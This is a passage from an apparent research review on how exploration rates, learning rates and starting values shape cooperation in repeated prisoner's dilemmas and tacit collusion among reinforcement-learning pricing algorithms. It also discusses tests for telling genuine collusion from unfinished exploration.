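Bertrand and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network first trained against a random partner and learned to defect. It then played against itself while exploration fell from 1/2 to 0.01, or from ε = 1 to 0.02 under the usual definition. It also reached Pavlov, but by a different route. It began to cooperate first after rounds in which it had cooperated alone, then after joint defection, and then after joint cooperation. It started to punish, by defecting after it had cooperated alone,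 only around iteration 6,000. For a while, then, it cooperated even with a partner that had just exploited it, but its only partner was a copy of itself, so no other player could take advantage of this.

Self-play is the main limitation of these results, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. Because the agents share a table, both change strategy in the same round. When they first try cooperation after a long period of defection, each meets a cooperating partner and earns 3.6. If they had separate tables, random actions would soon make the tables differ, and one agent might try cooperation while the other still defected. It would earn 1.8 and have reason to stop cooperating.

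### Two agents that learn separately

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each agent its own Q-table with random starting values. Their agents used expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that values the next state at the average of its Q-values, weighted by the probability that the agent picks each action, exploration included. In one set of 1,000 runs, with ε = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the agents ended up cooperating almost all the time. So cooperation doesn't require self-play or specially chosen starting values.

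To find out why, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from the learning process by replacing each agent's individual experiences with their exact averages, given both agents' current strategies. Only the starting tables were still random. If the agents also switched immediately to the best reply, at most 1 in 64 starting points led to Pavlov, whatever the payoffs, exploration rate and discount factor. With slower learning, the proportion rose to between 40 and 50 percent when both the learning rate and ε were below about 0.1. When both were above this level, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

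Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced chance by having the agents play a batch of rounds with fixed strategies, average what they had observed and update their tables. A batch of one round is ordinary learning, and an infinitely long batch removes chance altogether. With ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.99 and batches of a few thousand rounds, the share of runs at Pavlov rose above 80 percent, about twice the share without chance. The shares at grim trigger and always defect rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that chance dislodges agents from those two strategies more easily than from Pavlov, but they have no theory that explains this.

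The average level of exploration determines whether Pavlov is an equilibrium and how many starting points lead to it. Exploration also causes the helpful fluctuations, since payoffs in this game are not random and the agents' exploratory actions are the only source of chance in a run.

This creates a trade-off in choosing ε. In further simulations, agents with ε = 0.3 rarely cooperated, while agents with ε = 0.03 took longer to reach cooperation than agents with intermediate rates. Pavlov was still an equilibrium at ε = 0.3 in both games that Barfuss and Meylahn used. As in the self-play simulations, cooperation had become rare well before exploration was high enough to eliminate the equilibrium that supports it.

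Ordinary learners needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while learners with batches needed about 100,000. In an early study, Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two Q-learners. Barfuss and Meylahn think that study used too few rounds and too little exploration for cooperation to appear.

### Where cooperation begins

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effects of a much wider range of payoffs and settings. The study simulated pairs of ordinary Q-learners with one round of memory in 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate ε, running 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. The learning rate and ε were constant within a game and ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 across combinations.

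Schaefer counted a pair's final strategies as cooperative if the agents would recover from joint defection and neither would be exploited more than half the time. Grim trigger does not qualify. Most of the cooperative pairs used Pavlov, always cooperated, or alternated between joint cooperation and joint defection. As conditions became more favourable to cooperation, unconditional cooperation tended to replace Pavlov. Agents that always cooperate do not punish defection, so a high count of cooperative pairs does not show that the agents learned to collude in the narrow sense, which requires punishment.

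Cooperative strategies began to appear when the game satisfied, approximately,

pull towards cooperation / pull towards defection = K(α) × ε × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side comes from an evolutionary model of a population whose members play either grim trigger or always defect, and it depends only on the payoffs and the discount factor. Schaefer fitted K to the simulations separately for each learning rate, so the formula summarizes the simulation results and is not derived from the Q-learning rule.

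The right side is the threshold that a game must exceed for cooperation to begin. A tenfold increase in ε raises this threshold tenfold. Increasing the learning rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raises K from about 31 to about 1,400 and multiplies the threshold by more than 40. In the common-pool game with g = 1.5 and δ = 0.85, the ratio of the two pulls is about 630. Cooperation should therefore begin only when ε is below about 0.08 if the learning rate is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.05, it should begin at every exploration rate that Schaefer tested.

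Schaefer also tested how much the starting values matter. In the main simulations, every Q-value began at the value of permanent joint cooperation. When every Q-value began at the value of permanent joint defection instead, cooperation was less frequent throughout, but it began to appear under about the same conditions. Over a million rounds with constant exploration, optimistic starting values therefore made cooperation more common but were not necessary for it.

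### When the learning rate selects the equilibrium

Exploration rates and learning rates varied together in much of this work. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* separates them. Its agents explore at a constant rate and keep their strategies fixed during long batches, while they learn what each action is worth against the partner's current strategy. After each batch, an agent moves the Q-values that govern its behaviour a fraction of the way towards the new estimates. This fraction is the policy learning rate. If it is 1, the agent switches immediately to its best reply.

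To keep the mathematics manageable, the paper assumes agents can tell only whether both cooperated in the last round. This rules out Pavlov, which has to distinguish joint defection from defection by one agent, so the only possible equilibria are grim trigger and always defect. Where both exist, agents that switch policy immediately reach grim trigger from a quarter of random starting points. For other policy learning rates, the paper proves only that this proportion is between 1/16 and 3/4. In one simulated setting, changing policy very gradually increased the proportion by almost 150 percent.

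The reason is clearest when one agent starts with always defect and the other with grim trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. If the defector switches first, both end up with grim trigger, and if its partner does, both end up defecting. When agents switch immediately but each randomly skips some updates, the two outcomes are equally likely. When agents adjust their Q-values gradually, the one with more to gain usually switches first, because its Q-values are moving toward a target further beyond the point where its preference reverses.

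In the common-pool game with g = 1.8, δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the defector's new estimates make cooperating after joint cooperation worth about 3 more than defecting, while its partner's make defecting worth only 0.2 more. For very gradual changes, the paper's formula gives a 97 percent chance that this pair ends up with grim trigger. Defection has the advantage in a game with payoffs of 0.8 each for joint cooperation, 0.5 each for joint defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner, where the same formula gives a 39 percent chance of grim trigger. These figures assume batches long enough to make the estimates exact. In both games, immediate switching gives a 50 percent chance at the same exploration rate.

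## Exploration decay in simulated price competition

A pricing program with 15 prices and a memory of both sellers' last prices has 3,375 Q-values to estimate, compared with eight for an agent in the prisoner's dilemma. The speed at which its exploration fades therefore also determines how much of its Q-table it fills in. The 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues is the standard experiment on such programs, and most later simulations are variations on it.

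### The experiment

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. If a seller charges p and its rival charges q, the seller's sales are

exp(4(2 − p)) / [ exp(4(2 − p)) + exp(4(2 − q)) + 1 ]

The cheaper seller sells more but does not take the whole market. The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who choose neither product. In the Nash equilibrium of this stage game, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 a round. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. If both sellers charge this monopoly price, either can cut its price to about 1.66 in the next round and earn 0.41, while the rival earns 0.20.

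Each simulated session runs as follows:

1. The sellers fill their tables with the value that each price would have if the rival priced at random for ever.
2. In every round, each seller sees the last two prices and picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It follows the epsilon-greedy rule, and ε fades exponentially at speed b.
3. Each seller updates the Q-value of the price it has just charged, with a discount factor of 0.95.
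4. The session ends when neither seller's greedy price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row.

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a seller's average profit at the end, π_N its profit in the Nash equilibrium and π_M its profit at the monopoly price. The gain is 0 at Nash and 1 at monopoly. The price grid skips the exact Nash price, and sellers who both charge the nearest price above it already score 0.12.

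In the main case, with b = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 0.15, the gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, the researchers forced one seller, after learning had finished, to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then went back to following their learned strategies. The rival cut its price too, and prices rose back over several rounds. Where both sellers had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival's next price was about 1.54, however deep the original cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in about 95 percent of cases and lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average.

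After a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to a rest point. None of the sellers learned grim trigger. When sellers gave future profits less weight, with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16, as it should if punishment holds prices up.

### What a decay rate buys

At b = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a seller makes 250,000 random moves, an average of 74 for each pair of state and price in the table. Calvano and colleagues put the number of visits per pair at about 20.

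Their figure is lower because it counts only visits that don't depend on greedy choices. For such a visit, both sellers must pick at random in one round, which sets the state, and the seller whose visits are counted must pick at random again in the next. This has probability ε³, which sums to about 83,000 expected visits over the run. After a small correction for random draws that land on the greedy price, that total gives between 21 and 22 visits per pair. The remaining random moves occur in states that greedy choices helped to produce, so a seller learns much more about some states than about others.

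About 90 percent of those purely random visits fall in the first 192,000 rounds, when each seller still picks its price at random at least 46 percent of the time. From these visits, a seller mostly learns what a price earns against a rival that is also experimenting and therefore does not punish. As *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out, no collusive strategy is a best response to a rival that prices uniformly at random. The sellers have to learn to punish later, from the narrower experience they gain once they mostly follow their tables. This helps to explain why sellers in the main case took more than 1.5 million rounds to settle, even though permanent random pricing would produce 20 visits per pair in 67,500 rounds.

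At the same decay rate, agents explore each entry much less when the table is larger. The appendix by Calvano and colleagues contains several variants that keep b at 4 × 10⁻⁶ but use larger tables.

| Market | Q-values per seller | Random moves per Q-value | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices | 3,375 | 74 | 0.85 |
| Three sellers, 15 prices | 50,625 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Four sellers, 15 prices | 759,375 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
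| Two sellers, 15 prices, two rounds of memory | 759,375 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Two sellers, 50 prices | 125,000 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, 100 prices | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The gain is lower in all the larger problems, but it does not closely track the number of random moves. Two sellers with 100 prices have slightly fewer random moves per Q-value than four sellers with 15, yet earn a much higher gain. Adding sellers also makes undercutting more tempting, so the table cannot show how much of the decline comes from limited exploration.

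For three sellers, the researchers tried to restore the lost exploration by cutting b to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which gives about 82 random moves per Q-value. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.05. The gain rose from 0.64 to 0.75, which reflects both changes.

### Varying exploration on its own

The cleanest evidence on exploration comes from the main grid of the 2020 study, in which Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 decay rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and kept the rest of the market unchanged. At the fastest decay, a seller makes only 50,000 random moves in total. The profit gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across the whole grid. It tended to be highest when exploration faded slowly and the learning rate was low, but it fell when exploration faded too slowly or the learning rate was too low.

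The decay rate had a larger effect on how well the sellers responded to each other. With fast decay, they often failed to play best responses even along the path they followed. In the main case, both sellers played best responses in about half of the sessions. Their mistakes usually reduced their payoff by less than 0.5 percent of what was attainable, and the average loss never exceeded 1.2 percent at any point of the grid. Punishment appeared throughout the grid and was harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

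A slower decay gives the sellers more rounds of greedy play to learn from as well as more experiments, and the grid does not separate the two effects. The sellers' strategies settle only when exploration is nearly over, so sessions lasted from about 400,000 rounds at the fastest decay to several million at the slowest. In the main case, ε had fallen to about 0.25 percent by round 1.5 million. The grid also contains no schedule that keeps ε constant, so its results apply only to exploration that decays over time.

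In the appendix, changing only one seller's decay rate lowered joint profits somewhat. The average gain fell from 0.85 to 0.77 when that seller explored for twice as long as its rival, and to 0.80 when it explored for half as long. The seller that explored more did worse than its rival, which matters when firms choose their own exploration rates.

In another test, Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had already learned to charge high prices, gave each a new partner and switched random exploration off. The gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2 because each seller had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. When the researchers switched exploration back on for the new pairs, the gain reached 0.84. Trained sellers could thus find a new high price mostly by adjusting to each other's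 greedy choices, though random exploration raised the gain further.

### Changing exploration along with something else

As a control, Calvano and colleagues gave the sellers no memory and no weight on future profits, so punishment could not keep prices high. The profit gain was 0.185, not far above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. The sellers played the Nash equilibrium in 27 percent of sessions, and their average loss from not playing a best response was 1.3 percent.

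These sellers converged in about 5,000 rounds, according to the appendix. But unlike the sellers in the main case, they had no memory, a discount factor of 0, a learning rate of 0.25 instead of 0.15, and a decay rate of 10⁻⁴, which is 25 times as fast. The low prices fit the idea that collusion needs memory and patience, but because all four settings changed at once, we can't tell how much each one mattered. The convergence time is also hard to reconcile with the stated decay rate, at which a seller would still have a 61 percent chance of picking its price at random in round 5,000.

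Replacing epsilon-greedy with softmax exploration left the gain in a similar range. In one example with a falling temperature, the gain was 0.86, and the sellers converged in fewer than 400,000 rounds. However, they learned to respond to each other less well. Both played best responses in only 9 percent of sessions, compared with 50 percent in the main case, and a forced price cut was profitable in about 16 percent. The learning rate in this example was 0.05, a third of the main case's, so this comparison, too, changes more than the exploration rule.

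Optimistic starting values had the strongest effect. The researchers turned off random exploration and set every Q-value to 10, well above 6.7, the value of charging the monopoly price forever. The gain reached 0.98, and 95 percent of forced price cuts were unprofitable. Optimistic sellers without memory also ended with high prices in the report's opening example, so this way of exploring can support high prices with or without punishment.

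Random exploration with other starting values gave gains between 0.72 and 0.88. The lowest gains came from starting tables that assumed a rival playing either the Nash price or grim trigger. The starting table still affected the results after long exploration, even though an initial Q-value keeps only about 3 percent of its weight after the roughly 20 purely random visits.

### When exploration ends early

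Chica and colleagues prove that sellers with memory will all charge a high price from the moment exploration stops if every seller's Q-table then meets two conditions. First, the high price has the highest Q-value both in the current state and in the state where every seller has just charged it. Second, in the latter state, no other price has a Q-value above the value of charging the high price forever, which is about 6.7 for the monopoly price in the market above.

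Neither condition requires undercutting to be unprofitable in the actual market. The other prices only need low values in the tables, either because the sellers learned that rivals punish or because they never tried those prices. If the table values start at 10, the second condition fails until the sellers have tried the alternatives, so optimistic starting values prevent them from settling on a price only because they haven't tried any others.

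The result also covers exponentially fading exploration, which eventually stops for good. It doesn't establish how often the conditions hold when exploration stops, and the paper's explicit probabilities are for much shorter exploration. For softmax sellers whose tables start at zero, the lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most 1 in 50,625 with two sellers and 15 prices. The bound rises if sellers explore less, learn faster or earn more at the high price.

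Another bound, for tables that start with random values, requires the learning rates used during exploration to total less than 1/4. The main pricing experiment uses a learning rate of 0.15, so two rounds would exceed that limit. The theorem shows that very short exploration can produce permanently high prices, but it does not explain the gain of 0.85 after 250,000 random moves. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration, the second condition reflects what sellers have learned about punishment.

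### Bandits and neural networks

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler and co-authors, examines whether high prices survive when sellers use bandit algorithms, which do not condition on past prices and so cannot punish rivals for undercutting. It proves that "mean-based" algorithms almost surely end close to the Nash price if identical sellers face linear demand or if all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Mean-based algorithms almost never choose a price once its average reward has fallen clearly behind another's. One example is Exp3, which picks prices with probabilities that depend on their accumulated rewards.

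The simulations also include epsilon-greedy sellers, confidence-bound sellers and sellers using Thompson sampling, which draws a guess about each price's profit from the seller's current beliefs and charges the price with the best guess. Only the confidence-bound sellers ended with high prices. This held under linear demand, under demand similar to Calvano and colleagues', and when all buyers went to the cheapest seller. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly fell to the Nash level when sellers in the same market used different algorithms.

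This pattern fits the earlier finding that identical confidence-bound learners experiment in the same rounds. The results for epsilon-greedy are less clear, because the outcome in Douglas and colleagues' simulations depended on whether ε decayed.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared sellers that use tables with sellers that use neural networks. They simulated two sellers in three markets. In the first, the cheaper seller served all buyers. The second added a limit on how much a seller could supply, and in the third, demand took the same form as in Calvano and colleagues' market. The sellers used ordinary Q-learning, deep Q-learning, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of different prices directly and in limited steps.

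Tabular Q-learners tended to charge the highest prices, and their prices varied most. Both kinds of neural network generally ended closer to the Nash price, and mixing the two lowered the chance of high prices further. When a network competed against a Q-learner that had already finished training, the network soon earned more. These comparisons change the whole learning method, so they do not show whether the networks priced lower because they explored differently.

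Deng and colleagues found that Q-learners with higher learning rates consistently earned more than slower ones, but in the appendix to the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, the seller that updated more slowly earned more. So no single rule about whether faster or slower learners earn more can hold for all pricing simulations.

### Exploration that the algorithm adjusts itself

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, learns how much to explore in each state. One neural network estimates the value of prices, and another sets the mean and spread of the distribution from which the seller draws its price. The algorithm raises its temperature, the weight it gives to randomness, when the average spread across states is too small and lowers it when the spread is too large. A seller can therefore explore less in states where one price is clearly best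 than in states where the best price is uncertain.

The seller sets prices at random for the first 128 rounds. After that, most of its experiments are small departures from the price it already favours. If the draws are roughly normal, the paper's target implies a typical deviation of about 0.02, on a price range about 0.54 wide. An epsilon-greedy seller, when it experiments, is as likely to try the lowest price as the next one on its grid. The algorithm also stores up to 100,000 past rounds and keeps learning from random samples of them, so an early experiment can still affect what it learns much later.

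The simulation used the demand and costs of Calvano and colleagues, and sellers had a memory of one round. Over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds, prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. The final gain averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Sellers that priced uniformly at random would have a gain of about 0.4, so a positive gain alone is weak evidence of learning.

The paper therefore repeats the forced-deviation test with exploration switched off. Only 36 percent of the price cuts were unprofitable, compared with about 95 percent in the 2020 study. The share was 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to Nash, so it did not grow steadily as the sellers learned to charge more. But the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. In the runs that passed the test, sellers answered a cut with a one-round punishment and then raised prices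 gradually.

At one round per hour, 50,000 rounds take about six years, while the 1.5 million rounds of the earlier main case would take about 170. But this comparison doesn't show that exploration caused the faster learning, because the new sellers also choose from a continuous range of prices, use neural networks, and maximise average profit instead of discounted profit. With three sellers and the same exploration settings, the gain fell only to about 0.25.

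The same paper reports that PPO reached gains above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did, whereas Deng and colleagues found that PPO generally ended near the Nash price. Their experiments included the same form of demand, so demand alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Knowing which algorithm a firm uses is therefore not enough to predict its prices.

### What each experiment teaches a seller

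A seller's data depend on how often it experiments and how much it learns from each experiment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared two ways of updating, as Chica and colleagues recount. Prices could stay close to the monopoly level under asynchronous updating, in which a seller revises only the value of the price it charged. They became competitive under synchronous updating, in which the seller also revises the values of the prices it did not charge. This difference matches the theory of spontaneous coupling.

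Calvano and colleagues responded that how sellers explore also matters. The asynchronous sellers simulated by Asker and co-authors explored mechanically, while the sellers in the earlier work explored at random. Calvano and colleagues maintain that asynchronous sellers learn to punish when they explore at random, though researchers dispute whether these sellers' high prices reflect collusion or unfinished exploration.

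"Asynchronous" can also mean that firms change their prices at different times. In a simulation by Timo Klein, two Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices, each keeping its price for two rounds, and they too learned to charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues caution that committing to a price in this way may itself make coordination easier. Preliminary results in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* are consistent with this. Soft actor-critic sellers earned higher profits and more often played best responses to each other when they moved in turn.

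In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, sellers explore independently, estimate demand and then charge the price that looks best. A small calculation shows how their prices can rise. It uses the same two sellers as before, who have no costs, each sell 1 − p + 0.5q units and have a Nash price of about 0.67. Each seller first draws prices uniformly between 0 and 1 and estimates its demand from its own price alone.

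The rival's price averages 0.5 during this phase and is unrelated to the seller's own, so each seller correctly finds that it loses one sale for every unit it adds to its price. It estimates its demand as 1.25 − p and charges 0.625, slightly less than the Nash price. From then on, the two sellers charge the same price in every round. If they add these rounds to their data and estimate again, a seller's own price tends to be high when its rival's is high, so each seller underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price.

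Once a single common price dominates the data, new estimates would confirm only a price of about 0.81. This figure depends on the range of prices explored, but not on the number of random rounds, as long as the sellers spend many more rounds at the common price. If both sellers had explored an equally wide range centred on 0.67, their estimates would have confirmed the Nash price.

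## Whether high prices show collusion or unfinished exploration

Learning sellers may keep prices high because they punish price cuts, so that undercutting doesn't pay. Alternatively, undercutting may pay and the sellers have failed to discover it. Calvano and colleagues call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. Sceptics think that much of what looks like the first is really the second. Their argument has three premises:

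1. The sellers stop exploring before they know their best responses to each other.
2. If they explored better, they would find the profitable price cuts, and prices would fall.
3. High prices that rest on such mistakes are errors, not collusion.

### Where the mistakes could come from

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made an early version of this argument with a simulated electricity market. A few companies each ran a fleet of batteries, and Q-learning programs controlled when each company bought and sold power. The programs' only inputs were past market prices and their own payoffs, yet they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated programs, could be the cause.

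The conference abstract *Algorithms in Power Markets* also reports on possible remedies. Adding a player that tried to maximise social welfare did little. Giving each small generator its own independent algorithm worked better, as did having a market participant discipline the programs while they were still learning. The benefit of separate algorithms is weak evidence about exploration, since more sellers usually means more competition. The benefit of discipline during learning suggests that the outcome depends on which participants the programs face while they learn, but this would also be true of programs that learn to collude.

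*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) proposes a more specific source of error. Each seller first estimates what a price earns while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates persist even though they are wrong once both sellers choose the prices they have estimated to be most profitable. As both explore less and less, they may not discover that undercutting is profitable.

A small calculation shows how this can raise prices in the market of the 2020 pricing experiment, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Suppose two sellers without memory or concern for the future price at random until they know what each price earns on average, and then both stop exploring at once. They start by charging 1.58, which earned the most against a random rival, at 0.314 a round. When both charge it, each earns only 0.266, so they lower their estimate of its value and move on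 to the next price. The same thing happens with the other prices they try until they reach 1.70. That price earned 0.301 against a random rival and earns 0.304 when both charge it, so they stay there. Either seller could now earn 0.321 by charging 1.58 alone, but both underestimate that price because they last tried it when the rival was charging it too.

This calculation assumes that the sellers always move together. A seller that experimented alone a few times would learn that 1.58 is profitable, so the outcome depends on how much sellers still experiment once their rivals have mostly settled. Differences in this late experimentation may explain why results for sellers without memory differ. Lambin reports that a memoryless version of the 2020 experiment also produces prices above the Nash level, and concludes that punishment doesn't explain the high prices. In the 2020 study's own memoryless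 control, however, profits were not far above what the price grid alone can produce. Even if sellers without memory do reach high prices, that would prove only that high prices don't require punishment, and sellers with memory might still rely on it.

### Counting strategies in a market with two prices

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplified the same market so that they could identify every strategy. Their sellers had one round of memory and could charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price, which makes the stage game a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 0.368 and leaves its rival 0.118.

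In 41 percent of 1,000 runs, both sellers ended up playing Pavlov, which answers a price cut with one round of low prices. Another 2.4 percent ended with grim trigger and 3.6 percent with permanent low prices. In the remaining 53 percent, the two strategies did not form an equilibrium. By the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, but Pavlov and grim trigger can account for at most 43 of those percentage points.

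This supports the first premise, but the standard is strict, because each strategy must be a best response even after rounds that never occur. Two tit-for-tat sellers would fail it, even though they punish price cuts and neither could gain by making one. The 53 percent may therefore overstate how often a seller could have earned more. In the 2020 experiment, about half of the sessions passed a looser test that covered only the path the sellers followed.

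### The reply: random exploration and optimism

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attribute spurious collusion mainly to exploration through optimistic starting values. The sellers in this report's opening example had no memory, but the researchers also tested sellers with one round of memory and varied how much they valued future profits.

With optimistic starting values, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero, so the threat of punishment could not have sustained them. With random exploration, impatient sellers priced competitively, while patient ones earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. Sellers punished forced price cuts under random exploration but not under optimistic starting values. When sellers without memory combined the two ways of exploring, prices came closer to cost as the share of random exploration grew.

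The sellers that explored at random also began with neutral estimates, so the comparison changes both the starting values and the way of exploring. These sellers may also have explored very little. The paper's reported decay rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times as fast as in the main 2020 experiment and allows about 2,500 random moves, which is plenty for a memoryless seller with 15 prices. If the same rate applied to sellers with memory, they made fewer than one random move for each of their 3,375 Q-values. In that case, neutral starting values may explain much of the difference. Optimistic starting values also don't always produce spurious collusion, since the optimistic sellers with memory and patience in the 2020 study punished price cuts.

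The reply relies on two tests. The first removes the sellers' memory or patience to see whether prices fall. If prices stay high, punishment isn't needed to explain them. If they fall, punishment is a plausible explanation but not the only one, because patience also affects learning. Xu and Zhao, for example, attributed the high prices of their patient sellers to slow learning. This test also compares kinds of seller, so it doesn't show what any particular pair has learned. The second test examines the learned strategies directly by forcing a price cut.

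### Hard cases for the tests

den Boer and colleagues construct a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Both sellers charge the high price as long as both did so in the last round. If the first seller cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut costs the first seller more than it gains if its discount factor is above about 0.27. But if the second seller cuts its price, the first does not respond. The second could undercut forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338.

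Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would expose this pair. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price increases and cuts, and counting the runs that show punishment, because an average can hide runs that show none.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge Epivent and Lambin's finding that sellers in the 2020 experiment also punish a rival for raising its price. This doesn't rule out collusion, since grim trigger does the same, but outdated estimates could also explain it. A seller's estimates for unusual price combinations come mainly from the period when both sellers priced at random, and the best price against a random rival is 1.58. Sellers that have settled on 1.78 may therefore lower their prices after any unexpected price. This would fit the rival's reply of about 1.54 in the 2020 experiment, which did not depend on the size of the forced cut. Learned punishment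 would fit it too, so forcing a cut doesn't show how the seller came to respond that way.

A second hard case arises when no seller has tried a price cut that would be profitable, as in the lock-in described by Chica and colleagues. A forced cut reveals the mistake at once, because the rival keeps its price and the cut is profitable, but ordinary price data would not. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which sellers' tables contain a grim trigger strategy. Those sellers charge the same constant high price, and the punishment never happens because nobody cuts the price. An authority that looks only for punishment can therefore miss locked-in prices that are just as high.

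Sellers that cannot see their rivals' prices are harder to classify. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, simulated sellers that chose among five prices and remembered only their own last price. Over 100 runs, prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival could not see the cut, so it did not react. The first seller then punished itself by lowering its price further for a few rounds and losing profit.

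The seller's table ranks a low price as the best move after a low price, so its estimate for a price cut includes the poor rounds that follow. To learn that it could cut its price and then do something better, it would have to experiment twice in a row, which becomes very rare as ε falls. The seller makes plenty of random moves overall, about 10,000 for each of its 25 Q-values at the decay rate Courthoud used, but most of them come while its rival is still experimenting too.

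Courthoud notes that this behaviour would fit a common definition of collusion, because the strategies contain rewards and punishments. But the rival's price doesn't depend on what the seller does, so a seller that undercut it in every round would earn more. To decide whether the high price is a mistake, it is useful to check whether the rival responds to a price cut. A test that only adds up the profits of the seller that made the cut would wrongly count this behaviour as enforcement.

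### Facing a fresh opponent

Courthoud proposes another test, which freezes one seller's strategy and retrains the other from scratch. He takes it as a sign of collusion if the retrained seller finds a more profitable strategy. The retrained seller did so both when the sellers could see each other's prices and when they could not. It found no better strategy against a rival that always charged the Nash price.

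The test detects sellers that could gain by changing their strategy alone. It would therefore flag sellers that charge a high price by mistake, but clear two sellers whose collusive strategies are best responses to each other, which is the best-enforced form of collusion. The following table shows the result each test would give in idealised cases with patient sellers.

| Sellers | Rival responds to a forced cut | Cut lowers later profits | Retraining pays |
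|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pavlov sellers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mismatched pair, first seller tested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mismatched pair, second seller tested | No | No | Yes |
| Both always charge the high price | No | No | Yes |
| Sellers that cannot see rivals' prices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both always charge the Nash price | No | No | No |

Retraining takes substantial resources and requires control over every seller in the market, so Courthoud also tried retraining on data recorded from a single seller. The retrained seller again chose lower prices, but its profits were not significantly higher when sellers could see each other's prices. Retraining on recorded data would also work poorly for locked-in sellers, whose data may contain no price cuts to learn from.

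A new opponent can also be a different algorithm. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit sellers that seem to collude. So the sellers' strategies do not protect them against every opponent, but they might still be best responses to the partners they learned with.

den Boer and colleagues matched a Q-learner in the 15-price market with Exp3, a bandit algorithm. They measured profits on the same scale as the profit gain, but discounted from the first round. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. Replacing one with Exp3 gave the newcomer 0.62 and left the remaining Q-learner with 0.26. However, the comparison covers only about 84,500 rounds, and at the end of them the Q-learner was still choosing at random 71 percent of the time. It shows that slow exploration is costly against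 a faster learner. It doesn't show how a fully trained strategy would cope.

### Which premises survive

The first premise holds for many but not all runs. The second depends on what "better exploration" means. Den Boer and colleagues varied how fast exploration faded in their two-price market and counted the runs that ended in Pavlov or grim trigger.

| Decay rate | Runs ending in Pavlov or grim trigger |
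|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | 16% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 54% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 55% |

Slower decay thus produced more collusion in the narrow sense, up to a point. One reason is that neither grim trigger nor Pavlov is an equilibrium while the sellers explore heavily. At a decay rate of 10⁻⁴, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium after about 6,600 rounds and Pavlov after about 12,300. If exploration has almost ended by then, few sellers find these strategies. The last tenfold slowdown made almost no difference, so much of the remaining failure to reach an equilibrium isn't due to too little exploration. When exploration never ended, with ε fixed at 0.1, far fewer runs ended in collusion.

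The second premise therefore holds for sellers with no memory or no patience, which price more competitively when they explore at random. Exploring more before exploration fades can help patient sellers with memory learn to punish.

The third premise holds for sellers that would profit from undercutting and don't know it. It need not hold for every pair that fails a strict equilibrium test, and tit-for-tat is a counterexample. The critics have also changed their position since 2022, when they wrote that Q-learning "has not been shown to collude". The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. The critics now mainly question whether any firm would want such a program.

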